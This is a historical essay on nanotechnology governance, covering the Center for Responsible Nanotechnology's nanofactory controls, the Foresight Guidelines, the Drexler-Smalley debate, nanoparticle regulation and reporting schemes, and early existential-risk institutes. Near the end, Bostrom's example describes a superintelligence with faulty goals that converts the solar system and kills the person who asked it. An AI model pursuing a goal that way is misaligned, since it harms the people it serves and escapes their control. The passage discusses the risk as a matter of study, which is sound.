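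Treder presented the idea at an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany, in October 2003, in a paper titled *Three Systems of Ethics*. The paper proposed a new international administration for molecular nanotechnology, because the centre believed no existing body could manage both the benefits and the risks. "We don't need it today," Treder said in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), but he thought creating it might take as long as twenty years. The centre admitted, as quoted in KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), that designing the system properly would be extremely difficult and putting it into practice harder still.

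The timetable did not work even by the centre's own estimates. Twenty years from 2003 is 2023, but Treder (2005) wrote in *A Time to Prepare* that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, probably would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020.

The centre also drew up a list of "Thirty Essential Nanotechnology Studies" for others to carry out. MERLOT's *Nanotechnology*, an entry in an online catalogue of teaching materials, gives the list's five sections: fundamental theory, possible technological capabilities, ways of bootstrapping the technology (using simple tools to build better ones), the capabilities of products, and policy. The centre expected a crisis and urged researchers to do the studies in parallel. The drawback is that the policy studies would have to begin before anyone knew what the machines could do. IEET's *Does 10% = Halfway?* suggested that completing the list "may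 take us halfway to where we need to go".

### Who would hold the key?

The plan requires someone to control the central library, and whoever held its signing key could make any factory build anything. If one country held the key, its rivals would depend on it for most of their manufactured goods and would have a strong reason to develop their own factories. If several countries shared it, they would have to decide how many of them must approve a new design. Any member could block a product for political reasons if approval had to be unanimous, while safety would depend on the least careful member if one signature were enough. Phoenix and Treder left these matters to later papers.

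The same difficulty makes the plan weakest against the danger Phoenix and Treder feared most. Locked factories would restrain citizens, but governments would want unlocked ones for their armed forces. Phoenix and Treder accepted that national security would require limits on weapons, but they did not explain how the administration would impose those limits on the states that had set it up.

A single unlocked factory could also defeat the scheme. Suppose somebody removes the lock from one machine and uses it to make others, each of which takes an hour to copy itself. After 24 hours there would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, and after 33 hours more than 8 billion, which is more than one for every person alive in 2003. The spread would be slower in practice, because people would have to supply the methanol and move the machines, but police would still have little time to respond. The controller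 could not switch these factories off, because whoever removed the lock would also have removed the off switch.

Phoenix and Treder wrote that the control structure could be made "virtually unbreakable", and pointed out that mobile phones and smart cards already used the necessary cryptography. The mathematics is very hard to break, but attackers usually get around it by stealing a key, bribing an employee or taking apart a device they own. Film companies had encrypted their DVDs, and in 1999 programmers published software that unlocked them. A nanofactory with a permanent connection and tamper alarms would be harder to attack than a DVD player, which works offline in its owner's home. But it would also be a far more valuable target, and its defenders would have to stop every attack.

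The permanent connection conflicts with another of the plan's aims. Phoenix and Treder wanted nanofactories to supply emergency aid quickly and cheaply, but an earthquake that cut the network would permanently disable every factory in the area that relied on it, just when people needed them.

### What the controls would cost in liberty

The controller would know where each factory was and what its owner had made with it. Phoenix and Treder suggested that the products might also contain tracking devices. An authority with these powers could refuse to approve a radio transmitter or a printing press as easily as a weapon, and nobody could legally make any of them without its permission.

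Phoenix wrote that a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers "to exert force on random people or property", and that it was crucial for the force to be incorruptible. His list of Guardian ethics includes "Take vengeance" and "Deceive for the sake of the task", which he admitted make many people uncomfortable. He hoped that banning the guardians from trading would keep them honest. The ban might prevent bribery, but guardians could still abuse their power in other ways.

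The founders knew that control could go too far. Treder warned in 2005 that efforts to stop misuse could threaten civil liberties through constant intrusive surveillance. A page on the website Nanotechnology Now described how tight restrictions could create a black market that supplies criminals, leading the authorities to respond with "a spiral of further repression". The centre proposed approving as many products as possible so that few people would want to evade the rules. This is sensible, but it requires an authority with every reason to be cautious to keep approving products freely for decades.

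### Factories without replicators

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which Phoenix and Drexler published in *Nanotechnology* in June 2004, gave stronger technical support to Phoenix's argument that nobody would need grey goo. Drexler had originally described assemblers as free-floating devices that copied themselves before building anything large, because a single assembler works far too slowly to make a useful product. The new paper described how to get the same rapid growth without free-floating devices.

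It is hard to fit everything a free-living replicator needs into something smaller than a bacterium, and most of it isn't needed to make a product. In a factory, each tool does one job, conveyors move the parts, and a shared power supply runs the tools. Factories can still multiply, because their tools together can make the parts for another factory.

*Grey Goo in Perspective* (Treder, 2004), the centre's press release on the article, compared a robot arm taken out of such a factory to an unscrewed light bulb, because it could do nothing by itself. The factory would be no more mobile than an office printer and could make nothing without purified chemicals. Foresight's embedded controls were meant to make an escaped replicator harmless, whereas this design would contain nothing able to escape.

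In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a newspaper article that month, Drexler (2004) called grey goo "an obsolete distraction". He still thought it would have been irresponsible in 1986 to describe the benefits without the dangers. But he wished he had chosen a less catchy name and had written sooner about desktop factories, so that readers would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He now thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies in a world of economic and strategic competition.

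Drexler and Phoenix made a good case that nobody would build a runaway replicator by accident, since engineers would have to add many difficult features that no manufacturer needs. Drexler went further and wrote that nobody had an incentive to do this work. But Phoenix had mentioned people who write viruses for fun, and in 2003 he and Treder had described a hidden replicator as an effective means of sabotage. Drexler acknowledged that physical law does not forbid such a machine. An unrestricted nanofactory would give a saboteur the tools to build it, so protection against grey goo now depended on restricting the factory.

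### Guidelines with scores

The article also changed the Foresight Guidelines. Jacobstein presented version 4 in Washington in September 2004, rewritten as three scorecards for professionals, industry and government. Companies were using similar self-assessments in their quality programmes, and he hoped that scores would let organisations check how well they followed what had been loose recommendations. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each guideline, with a maximum total of 40 each for professionals and industry, and 55 for government.

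Version 4 of the Foresight Institute's guidelines was stricter about replicators than version 3.7, which had not ruled them out. It stated that molecular manufacturing systems should make no use of self-replicating machines. It then stated that users should avoid such machines "except in approved and controlled circumstances", without specifying who would give approval. Any that people built had to be incapable of evolutionary change.

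Only one of the industry scorecard's eight guidelines dealt directly with materials already on sale, such as carbon nanotubes, which workers might inhale. The other seven concerned molecular manufacturing or replicators, and version 4 had no rule for guidelines that did not apply. A nanotube maker could claim full marks on those seven, and reach 35 points out of 40, even if it did nothing to protect its workers from inhaling nanotubes. Foresight considered precise scoring unnecessary at this stage, but the totals meant very little without it, and nobody outside the organisation checked them.

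Version 4 also defined a self-replicating machine as one that contains both the means to build devices like itself and the instructions for doing so. The centre's nanofactory would get its designs from a central library, so it would not count as self-replicating, even though such factories could double in number every hour. Foresight wanted unrestricted access to special-purpose systems that do not replicate, and wanted to limit the eventual spread of self-replicating ones to responsible developers. Neither rule covered a general-purpose factory that received its instructions from outside, and Phoenix and Treder worried most about this kind of machine.

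Jacobstein wrote version 5 for a conference in October 2005, after comments from Freitas, Joy, Kurzweil, Phoenix and others. He revised it substantially for version 6, an April 2006 draft that organised the discussion by class of technology.

| Class in version 6 | State in 2006 | Main risk | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoscale science and engineering | Already on sale | Particles that people inhale or absorb | Workplace hygiene and extended health rules |
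| Productive nanosystems (programmable molecular machinery that makes things) | Research, perhaps more than a decade away | What people make, such as cheap conventional weapons | Controls on particular products and uses |
| Autonomous replicators | Theoretical | Deliberate release as a weapon | Monitoring and defensive "immune" systems |

Version 6 placed non-autonomous replicating systems, which depend on something from outside, between the last two classes. Jacobstein thought these might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and defence, and could be made very safe with several layers of controls. He cited Freitas and Merkle's list of 137 design properties of replicators, each a possible place for a safety feature. He conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and embedded controls.

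The classes made it easier to regulate a product such as sunscreen without discussing global catastrophe, and a treaty could cover a particular weapon without covering manufacturing in general. Reynolds's law students had found that weapons made by molecular manufacturing might fall outside existing arms-control treaties. Version 4 had rejected adding molecular manufacturing as a whole to those treaties, because it was a means of production and not a weapon, but said that adding particular military uses might be appropriate. Version 6 kept this position and added that treaties might become easier to verify as sensors improved, at least when inspectors had better technology than the parties they were inspecting.

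Jacobstein's remark that talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult" was new to the Guidelines' account of their history. The corresponding passage in version 4 gives only the goal of winning endorsements. Version 6 names no organisation that had filled in a scorecard. According to the Foresight Institute, its research associate David Forrest presented version 6 at a meeting of the US Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works on the day of its release.

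### Drexler against Smalley

All these rules assumed somebody would one day build the machines. The best-known scientist to deny this was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that even if a single assembler placed a billion atoms per second, it would take about 19 million years to make an ounce of material. Assemblers would therefore have to replicate to be useful, and Smalley argued that they could not be made to work at all.

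He gave two reasons, which he called the problems of fat fingers and sticky fingers. An assembler would have to control both the atom it was placing and the atoms around it, and there would not be enough room for all the "fingers" this required, because they are made of atoms themselves. An atom might also bond to a finger and not come off in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a tool holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot, where it reacts. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can position parts for a reaction. In the two men's last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they do it in water. He asked what liquid Drexler's machines would use, since water rules out many of the materials that Drexler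 wanted to make. Drexler answered that they would use no liquid, and that moving the molecules mechanically would prevent unwanted reactions. Smalley did not believe that pushing two molecules together could give enough control.

Some experimental evidence already counted against the general form of the sticky-finger objection. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. But they did it slowly, at low temperature, with a large laboratory instrument, whereas a nanofactory's tools would have to repeat many different reactions billions of times with hardly an error. Smalley had not shown that such a factory was impossible, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine.

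Smalley was also worried about public opinion. He accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children", and assured readers that self-replicating mechanical nanobots would never exist. If he was right, Foresight and the centre had written unnecessary rules. A contributor to Foresight's website complained that the debate had "turned into a PR war". Nine months after the exchange, Foresight published a scorecard for professionals, in which it asked researchers to resolve disputes about feasibility quickly and openly.

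The centre reacted partly by changing its vocabulary. Treder (2004), in *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist*, explained that it had replaced "molecular nanotechnology" with "molecular manufacturing" because many serious researchers associated the older term with fantastic ideas. He admitted that the centre's conclusions were "by no means widely accepted" and that influential people disagreed, sometimes vehemently. The centre also stopped tying its definition to diamond. Any process now counted as molecular manufacturing if it was digital (each copy is either right or clearly wrong), worked at the nanoscale, could help make its own equipment, was programmable and had few errors.

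The centre's new example was folded DNA, which Treder thought might soon meet all five conditions, although its products would be much weaker than diamond. This gave the centre a partial answer to Smalley, since DNA works in water and chemists were already building shapes with it. It also weakened the case for urgency, because the weapons the centre feared depended largely on the strength and speed of Drexler's diamond-like machines.

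### The National Research Council's verdict

Congress had ordered a study that might have settled the matter, but the law, which the National Academies reprint, specified the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to put them in place. This is almost the opposite of Drexler's proposal. The committee still listened to his supporters. According to *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005), the centre gave the committee a talk in February 2005 on possible ways to develop the technology. Jacobstein discussed the Guidelines at a workshop on the subject that month.

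The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) covered both self-assembly and Drexler's kind of manufacturing. Foresight Institute's *National academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the council's finding that no experiment had shown self-assembly could make more complex devices. Biological machinery that works outside living cells offered a model for systems that go further, but their reliability was very difficult to predict, and there seemed to be no experiments to support a prediction. The council recommended experiments that would lead to a demonstration and provide results for checking the theorists' models.

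Both sides could claim some support from the review. The council did not repeat Smalley's claim that the machines were impossible, and Foresight welcomed its call for experiments. But the council gave no date and no estimate of performance, both of which the centre needed to persuade governments to prepare. The review would have given an official in 2006 a reason to fund laboratory work but little reason to plan a global administration.

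### What became of the centre

The centre stayed small but drew some official interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers invited Phoenix to join a panel. Foresight Institute's *Moving closer to real molecular manufacturing* describes a technical study, paid for by NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, of how to develop a nanofactory. In August 2005 the centre set up a task force of more than sixty members, according to *Center for Responsible Nanotechnology*, an entry in an online chemistry encyclopedia. Most official discussion was not about nanofactories. In June 2004 the National Science Foundation brought together representatives of 25 countries and the European Union to discuss responsible nanotechnology, but they considered only near-term products such as nanoparticles. Treder called the answers in the resulting report "worse than wrong: they are simply off-topic".

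By 2008 the founders were presenting their case to people who studied global catastrophes. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix still put a fast-moving arms race first in their list of dangers, which also included worldwide oppressive government. They now wrote only that "some form of international regulation may be required". Treder later became managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the centre gradually stopped producing new work, although its website was still online in June 2020. Treder had expected that molecular manufacturing would almost certainly exist by 2020, but Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that it did not exist and might not be feasible.

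## How nanotechnology rules came to be about nanoparticles: 2003 onwards

While the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was planning for nanofactories, manufacturers were already selling nanomaterials. Sunscreens contained particles of titanium dioxide and zinc oxide too small to leave a white film on the skin, and some cosmetics and coatings contained other nanoparticles. Governments could use their existing chemicals laws and inspectors to regulate these products, which they could not do with machines that nobody had built. The campaigners who did much to make nanoparticles a political issue had also wanted to stop molecular manufacturing.

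### The ETC Group's call for a moratorium

The ETC Group, a small organisation based in Canada, had campaigned against genetically modified crops. In July 2002 it called for "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002). It offered thin evidence, citing claims from a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of research animals and could seep into living cells.

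ETC Group's 80-page report *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, also dealt with molecular manufacturing. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), ETC proposed shutting down all research and development in that field and repeated its call for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. Nanotechnology Now reports that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology objected with its usual warning about secret research and a black market. That warning has little force against the moratorium on nanomaterials, because a government can easily find a company that sells products containing them, such as sunscreen, in shops.

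In April the ETC Group (2003) described a gap in the law. Nanoparticles were already in sunscreens, including some for infants, but regulators did not test a material at the nanoscale if they had already approved it in larger pieces. The gap matters because chemical reactions happen at surfaces, and small particles have far more surface for their weight. A cube one centimetre wide has a surface of six square centimetres, but cutting it into cubes ten nanometres wide increases the total to 600 square metres. Small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. Tests on the larger form may therefore not show whether a nanoparticle is harmful, although these differences do not prove that any particular nanoparticle is.

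The ETC Group (2003) also connected the two technologies, arguing later that month that nobody should trust industry with more sophisticated molecular technologies if it could not develop nanoparticles safely. Newspapers often made the connection more crudely. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* combined Joy's article, Crichton's novel and ETC's worries about toxicity in one story, and other British papers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. The prince wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and that runaway replicators belonged in science fiction. He was asking for more research on risks.

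No government declared the moratorium, but in June 2003 the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Hansard (2005) records that he wanted them to summarise the science, identify likely applications and consider the effects on health, safety, the environment and society. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of large companies, suspected that he wanted eminent scientists to declare nanotechnology safe and end the controversy.

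### The academies' report of 2004

The two academies published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies: Opportunities and Uncertainties* in July 2004. Their working group, chaired by the engineer Ann Dowling, discussed grey goo in an annex. The group found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing concerns.

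This was more cautious than Smalley's claim that such machines could never exist. It also did not address the main concerns of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which by then worried more about arms races and unrestricted nanofactories than about escaped replicators. But officials deciding what to regulate could set the whole subject aside on the working group's advice.

The working group thought most nanotechnologies posed no new risks. It was concerned about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that are free to move rather than fixed inside a solid such as a plastic. It recommended that, until more was known, factories and laboratories treat them as hazardous and keep them out of waste. It wanted a ban on releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. It also said that regulators should treat a chemical in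 nanoparticle form as a new substance, and that an independent scientific committee should approve nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products.

The academies rejected a general moratorium, but their proposals would have closed the gap that ETC had described. Corporate Watch claimed that the report had vindicated the groups that raised concerns. The report largely did so on nanoparticles, but the academies did not support shutting down research on molecular manufacturing.

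### The government's response

The British government replied in February 2005. It accepted many of the recommendations and promised to review the regulations, but turned down a dedicated centre for research on nanoparticle toxicity. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, doubted that the coordinating group the government created instead could make the research councils set money aside. Times Higher Education's *UK pledges to review nanotechnology regulations* quotes Dowling as disappointed that there was no new money for the research that regulation would depend on.

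Two years later the government's advisers agreed with her. The Council for Science and Technology's *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007) reported that Britain had spent £3 million in five years on toxicology and the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment. The academies had recommended £5 million to £6 million a year for safety research, or at least £25 million over five years. One research council alone was awarding £40 million a year to advance nanotechnology, and the trade department had invested £90 million over six years in commercialising it.

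The council also used a Samsung washing machine to show how hard it was to know what needed regulating. Samsung advertised the machine as releasing silver nanoparticles to kill bacteria, and critics worried about the effect on rivers and sewage treatment. The Health and Safety Executive decided that the machine did not count as nanotechnology because it released silver ions, which are single charged atoms. Silver in either form might still have harmed the bacteria that treat sewage.

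Later experiments gave some support to the academies' caution. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long, stiff ones caused inflammation like that from asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment showed that two materials made of the same element could need different rules because of their shape. It did not measure the risk to factory workers, because the mice had not inhaled the nanotubes.

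### Voluntary codes

Companies and officials first tried to manage these risks without new laws. In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the American campaign group Environmental Defense published the Nano Risk Framework. A company following it would describe a material and its uses, assess hazards and exposure from manufacture to disposal, decide how to control the risks, and revise the decision as it learned more. If data were missing, the company would assume a reasonable worst case or do the tests.

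DuPont tried the framework on three materials. One was iron nanoparticles for cleaning polluted groundwater, a use the academies had wanted to prohibit. DuPont decided not to use them on its own sites until it knew what happened to them underground. The decision suggests that a company could take the framework seriously, but DuPont's competitors were not obliged to do the same. A coalition of unions and campaign groups, including ETC, had rejected the draft framework in April 2007 as a distraction from legal controls.

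The Royal Society, the fund manager Insight Investment and an industry association developed the Responsible NanoCode for companies. Its seven principles made a company's board accountable for its use of nanotechnology and covered workers' safety, public health, wider social effects, honest marketing and dealings with suppliers. The drafters hoped investors would compare companies by how well they followed the code, much as Jacobstein had hoped companies would use Foresight's scorecards. No public ranking is known.

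The European Commission addressed its 2008 code to universities, funding bodies and governments. It recommended that scientists avoid research that would put nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics until the long-term safety had been studied. Under another clause, researchers should remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations. Some researchers objected to this because nobody can foresee every use of a discovery. The code was a recommendation to member states, so universities were not legally required to follow it.

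### Eleven submissions in Britain and 29 in the United States

The British and American reporting schemes are easier to assess, because officials counted the replies. The British environment department, Defra, asked organisations to send it any information they already had about the engineered nanomaterials they made or used. Defra (2006) explained that there was too little evidence to tell whether existing laws covered the risks, and the scheme was supposed to supply that evidence.

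The UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme opened in September 2006. Six organisations had reported by April 2007 (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Defra believed that more companies were preparing submissions, but the total was only nine by May 2008, with no new ones that quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total rose to eleven in the seventh quarterly report (CSEP Library, 2009), and the scheme closed in September 2008.

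The American scheme, which the EPA opened in January 2008, had two parts. In the basic part, the EPA asked for existing information on a material's properties, hazards, uses and safety precautions. In the in-depth part, it invited companies to help plan and pay for new tests. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records submissions from 16 companies and associations by the July deadline. By 8 December, 29 had submitted information, covering 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in testing.

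| Scheme | What it asked | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Risk Framework, 2007 | Assess and control a material's risks from manufacture to disposal | DuPont, which tested it on three materials; open to any company |
| Responsible NanoCode, 2008 | Follow seven principles, with the board accountable | Industry, investors, scientists and consumer groups helped to draft it |
| European Commission code, 2008 | Apply principles of precaution, openness and accountability to research | Addressed to governments, funders and researchers in the EU |
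| British reporting scheme, 2006 to 2008 | Send Defra existing data | 11 submissions by the seventh quarterly report: 9 from industry and 2 from universities |
| US reporting scheme, from 2008 | Send the EPA existing data, or help to produce new data | 29 companies and associations by December 2008; 4 companies agreed to help with testing |

The EPA considered its interim results successful, but admitted that many of the gaps in health and environmental data remained. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had worked with DuPont under a shorter name, objected in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that the submissions covered less than 10 per cent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials the EPA thought were probably in production. The EPA's advisers had said that success should depend partly on the participation rate and data quality, and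 the scheme did badly by that standard.

Some companies may have stayed out because they feared revealing trade secrets, a concern that the Council for Science and Technology had asked Defra to resolve. Others probably had no useful data. Companies also had little reason to volunteer, since one that reported a hazard might invite regulation while a competitor that reported nothing carried on selling. The Environmental Defense Fund had advised the EPA to prepare compulsory rules at the same time, so that companies would know the consequences of refusing, but the EPA did not do so.

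It is hard to say how many British organisations should have reported. *UK Creates List of Nano Stakeholders* (Bergeson, 2013) describes a later survey in which officials approached 268 organisations and 66 confirmed that they made, used or distributed nanomaterials. Some of the 66 may have entered the business after the scheme closed, and Defra had not aimed its scheme at distributors, but these differences do not easily explain the gap between 66 and 11.

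### Compulsory rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union gradually moved to compulsory rules. Since 2013 companies have had to notify the Commission before selling most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials, and to put the word "nano" beside those ingredients on the label. France introduced a national register in the same year.

The main change was to REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. The original law covered nanomaterials without mentioning them, so a company could register a chemical without explaining how its small particles differed from its large ones. The Commission examined the alternatives for years and commissioned Matrix Insight's *A Study to support the Impact Assessment of relevant regulatory options* (2014). It amended the law in 2018, and the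 changes took effect on 1 January 2020.

Companies must now describe each "nanoform" of a substance by its particle size, shape, surface area and surface treatment, and show that their safety data apply to it. A material counts as a nanoform if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Because the threshold is based on the number of particles, not their weight, a powder can be a nanoform even when nearly all its weight is in larger particles. For example, a powder is a nanoform if six in every ten particles are 10 nanometres wide and the other four are 1,000 nanometres wide. Each large particle weighs as much as a million small ones, so the small particles make up less than two-millionths of the total weight.

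This definition covers many ordinary pigments and fillers that nobody had sold as nanotechnology. But the tonnage threshold leaves out some nanotechnology, because a company that makes 900 kilograms of carbon nanotubes a year does not have to register them. Compliance was poor at first. When the amendment took effect, the European Chemicals Agency received far fewer updated registrations than it had expected.

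In the United States, the EPA decided in 2008 that a known chemical did not become a new one just because its particles were small. Nanoscale silver therefore did not count as a new chemical, but carbon nanotubes could, because their molecules differ from those of other forms of carbon. A reporting rule took effect in August 2017, nine years after the voluntary scheme began. Companies had to send the EPA one report on each nanoscale material they already made or processed, and must now report any new material 135 days before starting production. The rule requires roughly the same information as the voluntary scheme, but companies that refuse to provide it face legal penalties. It does not require new safety tests, and it exempts small firms.

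By 2025 European officials were also regulating particular materials. An EU regulation banned colloidal silver and nanoscale copper, gold and platinum from cosmetics, and shops had to stop selling the remaining products by November 2025. Regulators were still arguing over the evidence on titanium dioxide, a main ingredient of the sunscreens ETC had complained about more than twenty years earlier. The EU had banned it as a food colouring in 2022, but in August 2025 the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of a separate decision to classify some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The experts behind the classification had not taken every relevant factor into account when they assessed a key study.

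Britain kept the REACH rules after it left the EU, but set up its own register and postponed the deadlines for companies to supply full data. Meanwhile, exposure to nanomaterials has probably grown. *The Use of Metal and Non-metal Nanomaterials in Consumer Products* (2024), a study published by the British government, examined cosmetics, toys, textiles and protective equipment, and found nanomaterials in a growing range of goods.

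### What the public knew and thought

Officials and companies feared that nanotechnology would meet the same hostility as genetically modified food. Surveys found little sign of such hostility. The academies commissioned a poll of about 1,000 British people for their report, and only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology. Among the 19 per cent who could offer some definition, 68 per cent thought it would improve life and 4 per cent thought it would make life worse.

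Americans knew no more about nanotechnology. *Public Perceptions about Nanotechnology* (2004), by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, surveyed 1,536 of them and found that over 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. Asked to pick the most important danger to avoid from a list, about a third chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, about a quarter an arms race, about a fifth breathing in nanoparticles, and only about one in eight the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating robots. The researchers wrote the list, so the answers do not show that people had worried about any of these dangers before, but they suggest that *Prey* and the newspaper stories about grey goo had not caused a general panic.

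People in the industry often assumed that the public would approve of nanotechnology once they understood it. People who had heard more about it tended to view it more favourably, but they may have looked into it because they already liked new technology. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the assumption in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans. They gave some participants only a basic definition, and others two short paragraphs of equal length, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

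The information, which was the same two paragraphs for everyone who read it, divided people according to their values but left average opinion unchanged. Without it, about 61 per cent of people who favour free markets and traditional authority thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and so did about 61 per cent of people who favour equality and collective responsibility. With it, the figure rose to 86 per cent in the first group and fell to 23 per cent in the second.

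The experiment measured immediate reactions to a few sentences, and opinions formed that quickly may not last. Nanotechnology never became as large a political dispute as genetically modified food, perhaps because most people never had a reason to take sides. Still, the result is awkward for industry, its critics and Foresight. Industry and its critics had both counted on better public information, and Foresight had hoped to prepare people for molecular manufacturing by explaining the benefits and dangers in advance.

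### The effect on the advocates of molecular manufacturing

Drexler thought that his field had lost its name and its funding to nanomaterials. In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), he argued that research leaders had used the vision of molecular machines to win public money and then, when talk of the machines' dangers threatened that money, denied that they were possible. The 2003 Act fits part of this account, since it funded a large programme in which his kind of manufacturing got one study. He eventually stopped relying on the word "nanotechnology", and in *Radical Abundance* (2013) he wrote of "atomically precise manufacturing".

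Jones, who criticised the British government for neglecting toxicity, also doubted that Drexler's rigid machines would work well at a scale where molecules constantly jostle one another, and thought the soft machinery of living cells was a better model. He and other scientists on his side thought they were correcting a mistake, because attention to grey goo had taken time away from materials that workers might already be inhaling. The academies' advice to regulators rested on the same reasoning. It was sound advice about the next few years, which was all most regulators had been asked to consider, but Foresight and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted somebody to consider the next few decades.

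The new laws would do almost nothing about the dangers that the two organisations had described. REACH requires information about the size and toxicity of particles. A nanofactory and any weapon it made would be solid objects, and if they shed no particles, the rules on nanoforms would not apply to them. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had also asked who would control the designs, a question that a chemicals agency has no reason to consider.

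In 2005 Foresight renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute and began to promote less controversial, nearer-term uses of nanotechnology, such as clean water and energy. Version 6 of its guidelines, which has a separate class for nanoscale materials, dates from this period. The new focus made it easier for Foresight to talk to officials, but it also put Foresight in a field where universities, companies and regulators had far more money and expertise.

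The reporting schemes also tested voluntary compliance, which Foresight's 1999 guidelines had relied on, with insurance discounts as one of the rewards. The guidelines themselves were never tested. Nanomaterials offered better conditions for voluntary compliance than molecular manufacturing did, because the products existed, the companies could be identified, and governments asked for very little. Most companies still did not reply. Not every insurer acted as Foresight had hoped, either. In 2008 the American insurer Continental Western announced that it would exclude nanotubes and nanotechnology from its liability policies because it could not estimate the risk.

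## Institutes for risks to human survival, and the charge of speculation: 2004 to 2014

While regulators wrote rules for nanoparticles, a few philosophers took up dangers that the regulators had set aside. They discussed molecular manufacturing and superintelligence as existential risks, alongside nuclear war and engineered diseases. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, had brought these subjects together in a paper that grew out of a talk at a Foresight gathering. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked readers of Foresight's website for comments on the paper and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute.

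### Bostrom's ranking of the dangers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that trial and error cannot manage the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and wars that way because enough of them survived to learn. An existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it, or nobody able to recover.

Bostrom divided these disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further, perhaps because civilisation has collapsed after using up the most accessible coal and ores. In a "shriek", only a narrow part of what was possible comes about, as in a world run by a superintelligence with faulty goals. In a "whimper", the things people value gradually disappear.

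He ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. A destructive replicator seemed to him considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period when one malicious owner could kill everyone. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example was an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Accidental grey goo came sixth, because engineers could prevent it with embedded controls like those Foresight had recommended.

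Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it from the separate risks. He wrote that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives on average. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the same reduction would save 80. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people who may never exist matter as much as the living. It also requires knowing that a project has reduced the risk by such a tiny amount, which no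 known method can measure.

### Shields, democratic regulation and academic research

The Lifeboat Foundation, which Eric Klien started in the United States, favoured defensive technology. It planned "shields" against different dangers, including a NanoShield, a BioShield and an AIShield, with space colonies as a last resort. Freitas wrote the NanoShield proposal with Michael Vassar, later the president of the Singularity Institute. The proposal drew on Freitas's calculations about ecophagy.

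An advantage of a shield is that it does not depend on everyone obeying a rule. But Lifeboat could only publish plans, because building a worldwide network of defensive robots would take the money and authority of governments. Joy's objection to defensive nanomachines also applied to the NanoShield, and Vinge and Yudkowsky's doubts about restraining a superintelligence by force applied to the AIShield.

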